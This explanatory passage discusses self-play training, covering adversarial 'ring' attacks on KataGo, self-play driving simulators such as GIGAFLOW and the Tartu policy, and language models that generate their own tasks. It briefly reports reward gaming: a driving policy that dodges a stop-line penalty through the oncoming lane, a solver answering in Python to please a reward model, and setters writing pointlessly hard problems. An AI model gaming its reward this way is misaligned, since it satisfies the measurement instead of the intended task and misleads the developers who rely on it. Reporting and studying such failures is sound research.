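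Human games may have the same gap. Ju and colleagues trained networks on a million games between strong amateurs, with no self-play, and had them play against Wang and colleagues' adversary. The convolutional network lost 70% of the games, and the network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers lost 24%. Each game started from one of 24 positions that already contained a ring, so these figures don't measure how often the adversary could create one. The results show that a program can have this weakness without self-play and that its architecture affects how often it loses, although the pure transformer was vulnerable too.

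The evidence therefore supports a narrower criticism of self-play. Self-play did not create the difficulty with rings, which also affects networks trained on human games, but millions of self-generated games did not remove it. Those games lacked the relevant situations because nothing in training led either copy to produce them. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy, as DeepMind did for StarCraft, but they did not test this in Go.

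### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to train and improve. Its release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an optional feature from October 2025 for analysing games. If a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a good move that it had missed, it can take that move into account when the user returns to an earlier position. The feature helps after someone has found a blind spot, but doesn't change the network.

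In May 2026, the developers added experimental tools for training transformers. They released transformer networks later that summer, and AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis based on KataGo, reported "fewer misreads in complicated fights". This was a customer's view of ordinary analysis, not a test against an adversary. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates do not apply to the 2026 versions. However, their own transformer was also defeated, which is a reason not to assume that the new architecture has solved the problem.

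Former world number one Ke Jie said in a live stream in August 2026 that people can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described playing chaotic moves until the program, following along, slowly loses, and said this works even when the program has a nine-stone head start. He added that researchers had first found the method with a very weak AI, which fits Wang and colleagues' adversary. His account suggests that the weakness has outlasted the early repairs, but it isn't a test of any particular network.

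A month earlier, the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo 2–1, losing the first game badly and winning the third by 11.5 points (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026). Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards (羊城晚报, *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* makes the result sound like a return to human superiority, but the match measured how much help the best human needs against KataGo, not whether KataGo has blind spots.

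Shin said that KataGo's third move in the first game was completely unexpected and that all his preparation was useless after two moves. He had four days before the final game to adjust. In Wang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, KataGo was a frozen copy that could not learn from its defeats, so the same trick kept working. Tseng and colleagues suggest that updating a program while it is under attack could be another defence.

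### Searched-for and natural failures

One objection is that these attacks reveal little about the unfamiliar inputs a program would meet in normal use, such as the night-time images on which a face recognizer can fail without any attacker. Wang and colleagues' adversary needed about 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics chip, and it could query KataGo's network without limit. As far as the team knows, nobody had exploited rings before then, although KataGo had been in wide use since 2019.

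The objection is right about frequency, because the 97% win rate comes from an opponent trained specifically to beat KataGo and can't be used to estimate how often KataGo misjudges positions in games between ordinary players. Self-play has been very successful by the usual measure, which is average performance on the kind of position that strong players reach.

But the attacks differ from the tiny pixel changes that fool image classifiers, because both sides make legal moves and a person can understand the strategy, remember it and use it in new games. The search that found the strategy took a lot of computation, but it only had to happen once. The attacks may also work partly because they are unfamiliar to KataGo. In one game, an adversary played its first stone only on move 9. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, suggests that the unusual number of stones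 may push KataGo outside its training distribution, or that the odd opening may simply suit the way this adversary builds its groups.

Self-taught programs also have weaknesses that come up in ordinary play. Ladders are common, yet KataGo's developers gave its network a special input that marks stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. Professionals also use a complicated opening sequence called the Flying Dagger. *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' site, reports that a professional played it and exposed a weakness in the self-taught transformer. KataGo had needed hand-made positions to correct the same problem.

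How much a rare weakness matters depends on who can choose the inputs. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games may never see a large ring. In a competition, opponents would have good reason to learn how to make one, so the frequency of rings in ordinary games would no longer predict how often KataGo lost.

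## Simulated driving and self-generated tasks

KataGo's games against itself rarely produced a large ring of stones, so its developers had to add such positions by hand. Developers training a driving policy in a simulator can add unusual situations automatically, for instance by disabling traffic lights or making another driver brake without warning. After training, the policy must handle roads and people that the simulator did not contain.

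### Rules and rewards instead of labels

A simulator is a program that takes the current state of an artificial world and the learner's action, then computes the next state, what the learner can observe there and how much reward it gets. Pomerleau's first driving network used labelled images of simulated roads. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels, but someone has to write the rules of the artificial world and decide what earns a reward.

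A simulator's rules are never quite right, and a policy can learn to depend on the errors. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, describe early experiments in which simulated cars took sharp curves at speeds impossible on a real road. The team then limited the tyres' grip.

Domain randomization makes a policy less dependent on such errors. The developer doesn't try to find the one correct value of each setting, but has the simulator draw new values at random during training. Let $\xi$ stand for all the settings, such as the grip of the tyres and the length of the car, and let $J(\pi,\xi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ collects under them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest

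$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the developer chose for the settings. This is an average over a training distribution, just as the empirical risk is an average over a labelled set, and it guarantees nothing about settings outside $p$. The advantage is that widening $p$ may take only a line of code, whereas widening a labelled set takes new photographs and new labels.

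Sisask and colleagues varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% either way, without giving the policy these values. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a more detailed driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little.

### Tasks that are just hard enough

Varying tyre grip leaves the road layout unchanged. With procedural generation, a program builds new layouts as well. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI used it to measure how many environments a learner needs. Their benchmark, Procgen, consists of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates. After training on a few levels, agents did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap could take as many as 10,000 levels. The new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so doing equally well on both did not show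 that an agent could handle a different kind of level.

Many randomly generated tasks teach a learner little. If the learner always succeeds or always fails at a task, every attempt earns the same reward, so it can't tell which actions were better by comparing attempts. When the chance of success is $q$, two attempts have different results with probability $2q(1-q)$. This probability is 50% for a task the learner solves half the time, but about 2% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

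Adaptive generators therefore look for tasks that the learner can almost do. A generator whose only aim was to make the learner fail could build mazes with no exit. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, avoids this by training a second learner. It rewards the generator with the regret,

$$J(\pi_2,\xi) - J(\pi_1,\xi)$$

which is the second learner's reward minus the first's. A maze with no exit earns the generator nothing, because both learners fail, and neither does a maze that both always solve. If success is worth one point, a maze that the second learner solves 80% of the time and the first 20% of the time earns 0.6. But the method also gives no reward for a solvable task that both learners fail. Two copies of KataGo that misjudge the same ring would have a regret of zero.

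### 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving

GIGAFLOW is a driving simulator built at Apple for large-scale self-play. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a policy without any recordings of human driving. A single network controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, up to 150 in each of 38,400 simulated worlds. The agents drove 1.6 billion km, about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on eight graphics chips. The team puts the cost at under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

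The policy receives numbers describing its own vehicle, the road, the traffic lights, its next destinations and up to 20 other road users nearby. It does not use a camera. It earns a reward for reaching destinations and loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, uncomfortable acceleration and several other things.

The simulator has only eight road maps, all from CARLA, with 136 km of lanes in total. Stretching, skewing and flipping them gives 128 variants. Most of the other variety comes from domain randomization. Vehicles range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length and differ in how they respond to the controls. Traffic lights change at random intervals, and a fifth of the episodes have none. Up to 5% of agents sometimes fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

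Each agent also has its own random weights for the parts of the reward. An agent with a small collision penalty drives aggressively, and a few agents drive against the traffic. The policy receives the weights of the agent it controls but not those of the others, so it can't rely on other drivers to be careful.

Since most driving is uneventful, the training program discards about 80% of the experience. It keeps moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected. This more than doubled the speed of training and, in a smaller experiment, produced a more reliable driver.

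Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same policy on three benchmarks, each with its own scoring system. A perfect score on each is 100.

| Test | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, standard test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, long routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The CARLA results are weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar roads, because GIGAFLOW's maps came from CARLA. The other two benchmarks are better evidence of generalization, because they use real road layouts that were not in the training data. But the cars around the policy start from recorded positions and then follow a simple program that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The claim that the policy did well "amidst human drivers" is therefore too strong.

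The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The team reviewed each collision and judged that the policy was at fault and could have avoided it in only five cases.

### What 17.5 years without an incident means

In a separate test, the policy averaged 17.5 simulated years of driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash.

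The two figures measure different things. In the simulated test, every car was a copy of the same policy, with its reward weights set for safe driving. The team also removed the noise in the cars' movements, used CARLA's ordinary traffic lights instead of random ones, and made vehicles seem slightly larger to the policy so that it kept a greater distance. These choices are reasonable for building a stable traffic simulator, which was one of the aims, but they make the test much easier than a real city, where other drivers are not copies and a car must first detect what is around it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

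### A similar recipe in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues want to run a self-play policy on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They followed much of GIGAFLOW's recipe in another simulator, but trained on a detailed map of their own city. They tried both a transformer and Deep Sets, a design that resembles GIGAFLOW's network.

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps | 8, in 128 variants | 1 city | 1 city |
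| Length of lanes | 136 km | 436 km | 436 km |
| Parameters | 6 million | 596,000 | 638,000 |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Score on CARLA's test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Average share of route completed | 97% | 56% | 84% |
| Waymax score | 99.2 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

CARLA's driving score combines the share of each route completed with penalties for infractions. The transformer completed 84% of each route on average, so it lost most of its points through infractions. Its collision rates with other vehicles and pedestrians were broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's.

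The team watched 110 of the policy's red-light violations. About 84% happened because CARLA and the training simulator had different rules. The car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which CARLA penalises if the car is not yet fully in the intersection. For a recognizer, this would be concept shift, because the same situation has a different correct answer. The other 16% came from a gap in the reward. The training simulator's stop line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so the policy could avoid the penalty by going round the line through the oncoming lane.

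Another gap was that the team gave no penalty for failing to stop at stop signs, because Tartu has far more yield signs and its map does not distinguish the two. In 62% of the 117 violations they reviewed, the car had nobody to give way to. In 14%, it failed to stop when it should have and created a dangerous situation.

Some failures do seem to come from unfamiliar inputs. The policy sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn even though it had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were outside its training distribution because, unlike GIGAFLOW's policy, it had not trained on CARLA's maps.

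The comparison does not show how much the choice of map mattered. GIGAFLOW's network was also about ten times as large, and it trained on 15 times as much simulated driving as the Deep Sets model and more than 160 times as much as the transformer. In early experiments, larger networks made little difference in Tartu, but the team did not test them with anything close to GIGAFLOW's amount of driving. The result is still a warning that a similar method can produce a much worse driver when the maps, the reward and the scale change together.

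### Conventions that people do not share

Sisask and colleagues also set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. Copies of the transformer policy drove both cars, which never collided. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter, so the policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has right of way.

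Behaviour learned through self-play can work well between copies of a policy but fail with other drivers. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each can move to its left or its right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right, and collide otherwise. Self-play can settle on either convention, since both earn the full reward. A policy that always moves left would pass its copies safely but hit every driver who moves right.

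Driving requires cooperation, so a strategy can be perfect with one partner and disastrous with another. Go does not have this problem in the same form, because a perfect Go strategy is safe against any opponent.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. GIGAFLOW rules out much of this with nine reward terms, including one for driving in the correct direction. But people had to think of each term and tune it, so human knowledge of driving still entered the training.

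### More scenes and half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried a much simpler reward of one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or for leaving the road. Each "map" in their experiments is a scene from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which holds nine-second recordings of real traffic, with its road layout, starting positions and destinations. In the main test, the policy drives one car while everyone else repeats their recorded movements.

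The next table gives results on 200 scenes with unusually many crossing paths. The score is the share of attempts in which the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training scenes | Score, self-play alone | Score, with 30 minutes of human driving | At-fault collisions, self-play alone | At-fault collisions, with human driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
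| 100 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 4.9% | 2.6% |

As in Procgen, a learner that produces its own experience still needs many different environments, because copies of a policy can supply new behaviour but not new roads. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 scenes.

To add human driving, the team first trained a policy by behaviour cloning on 200 recordings, which make up the 30 minutes. This policy, called the anchor, is a poor driver that completes only 37% of ordinary test scenes without an incident. The team then froze it and trained a new policy by self-play, with an added penalty for behaving differently from the anchor:

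$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi(a\mid o)}\Big]$$

Here $\tau(a\mid o)$ and $\pi(a\mid o)$ are the probabilities that the anchor and the new policy give to action $a$ after observation $o$, and $\lambda$ is 0.075. Suppose the anchor slows down with probability 90% and keeps going with probability 10%. The sum is zero for a new policy with the same probabilities, 0.37 for one that is equally likely to do either, and 1.76 for one that reverses the anchor's probabilities. Because $\lambda$ is small, the reward can outweigh the penalty where copying the anchor would cause a crash. When several ways of driving earn about the same reward, the penalty favours the human one.

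On 10,000 randomly chosen scenes, the half hour of human driving cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. A policy trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6%. The remaining collisions were also milder. The share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The new policy drove more slowly, taking about 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, compared with 3.8 for self-play alone.

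However, the overall score barely changed, from 0.967 to 0.968, because the policy with human data had fewer collisions but left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% for self-play alone.

Drivers in replayed traffic also cannot brake or swerve in response to the policy. If the policy drives more slowly than the person whose car it has taken over, the car behind may run into it. The team therefore counts at-fault collisions separately, which requires a rule for assigning fault. They also tested the policies among cars run by a simple program that reacts to other traffic. On the 200 difficult scenes in this test, the human data reduced at-fault collisions from 3.8% to 2.8% and left the score at 0.89. The benefit was smaller than in replayed traffic, as one would expect if the data mainly teach human conventions, which the programmed cars do not follow.

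### Back to camera images

All these policies receive the positions of other cars as numbers, so the recognition problem has to be solved separately. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses images. The researchers first trained a teacher by self-play on lists of objects, much like GIGAFLOW's policy. A student then drove every car in a simulator that draws vehicles as boxes and lanes as flat strips. The student learned by DAgger, with the teacher instead of a human labelling the situations the student reached.

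To move to real photographs, the team used recorded scenes that had both a camera image and a simplified drawing. They trained the image-processing part of the network to respond to each photograph as it had to the matching drawing, and left the route-planning part unchanged.

On HUGSIM, a benchmark that reconstructs real streets from camera recordings, the self-play policy scored 38.5 on average, and the same network trained to copy human drivers scored 35.7. But on the hardest scenes, where other cars behave most aggressively, the copying policy did better, scoring 32.5 to the self-play policy's 21.6. Rowe and colleagues say that the copying policy drives fast enough to escape cars that try to hit it, while the self-play policy gives way and gets stuck. In collisions, the copying policy is moving at 5.3 metres per second on average and the self-play policy at 2.0.

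Another comparison used a simpler version of the network and varied only the training in the simulator. Behaviour cloning scored 18.6, DAgger with one learning car 30.1, and DAgger with the student driving every car 33.2. Most of the gain therefore came from training on situations the student's own mistakes led to, and the rest from self-play.

The simplified world contains no weather, unusual lighting or debris on the road. The network that interprets real photographs was trained on a fixed collection of paired images, so fog can still be an unfamiliar input no matter how much the planner has driven in simulation.

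### Language models that set their own problems

Some researchers have a language model invent its own training tasks. The model plays two roles, a setter that writes problems and a solver that answers them. As with PAIRED's mazes, the setter should write problems that are difficult but not impossible. The scheme also needs a way to check the solver's answers, because no human supplies the correct ones.

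*Absolute Zero* (2025) builds its tasks from short computer programs. For example, a program might reverse a list and remove the first item of the result. The solver might have to predict its output for the list 3, 1, 2, which is 1, 3. It might instead have to find an input that gives 1, 3, or write the program from a few examples and a description. The system runs the code to check each answer. It also runs every proposed program first, to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same result.

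Training on these generated coding problems also raised the average mathematics scores of two models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although the training included no mathematics practice.

Other systems rely on weaker checks. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), Agent0 treats the solver's most common answer as correct, while SPICE takes both questions and reference answers from documents. A majority vote can reinforce an error, because if the solver makes the same mistake in six out of ten attempts, that mistake becomes the accepted answer.

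Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or explanations, may have no single right answer. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score several answers from the solver to each request. The solver learns to favour answers that score above the average for that request, and the setter gets a higher reward when the average is low.

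Some early runs degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when code didn't help. To prevent this, the team had a frozen copy of the original model rate the quality of each exchange and added the rating to both roles' rewards.

The requests got harder. After 500 rounds, the setter asked how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, it asked for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a small scuba tank of air. In its reply, the solver claimed that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times that at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times. Errors in a program's output can be exposed by running the code, but a reward model that scores how helpful an answer looks may miss a factual error.

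Kuba and colleagues tested the trained model on requests that it had not generated, with GPT-4o choosing the better of two answers. The original model would win about a third of comparisons against itself, because ties count separately. Self-play raised the win rate against the original to 40.6%, close to the 40.9% from ordinary reinforcement learning on a standard set of requests. When they applied self-play after the ordinary training, the win rate rose to 43.1%. Most of that gain came from one collection of open-ended conversational requests, where the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. On a collection of typical questions from chatbot users, the model got worse. The team thinks the setter's requests were too orderly to prepare the model for these questions, so the generated tasks also had a narrow distribution.

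### When the problems stop being useful

Later work has found the improvement hard to sustain. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that existing methods plateau because the setter learns to write artificially complicated problems. These earn the setter a reward by lowering the solver's success rate, but they teach the solver little. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that language lacks the external rules that keep self-play in games meaningful. Nothing like Go's ban on illegal moves stops a setter from writing pointless questions.

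A set of questions can also be less varied than it looks. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes problems that are worded differently but require the same reasoning. For example, a question about two trains and a question about two water pumps may need the same equation. The paper also describes setters that return to old types of problem in later rounds. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites research that found collapse is normal unless developers filter the generated data and tie the reward to something real.

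One remedy is to give the setter outside material. In *SCOPE* (2026), the setter writes tasks based on documents, and a fixed copy of the original model rejects poor tasks and scores the answers. Without the quality checks, the setter went back to generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

A fixed judge may become too weak as the solver improves. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) therefore train the judge as well, using pairs of answers that they rank by how the model produced them. For example, they assume that an answer is better if the solver split the problem into parts and combined the results than if it answered in one go. They identify training the judge as the main reason their system kept improving. The ranking needs no human labels, but the judge learns the wrong preference whenever the one-go answer was better.
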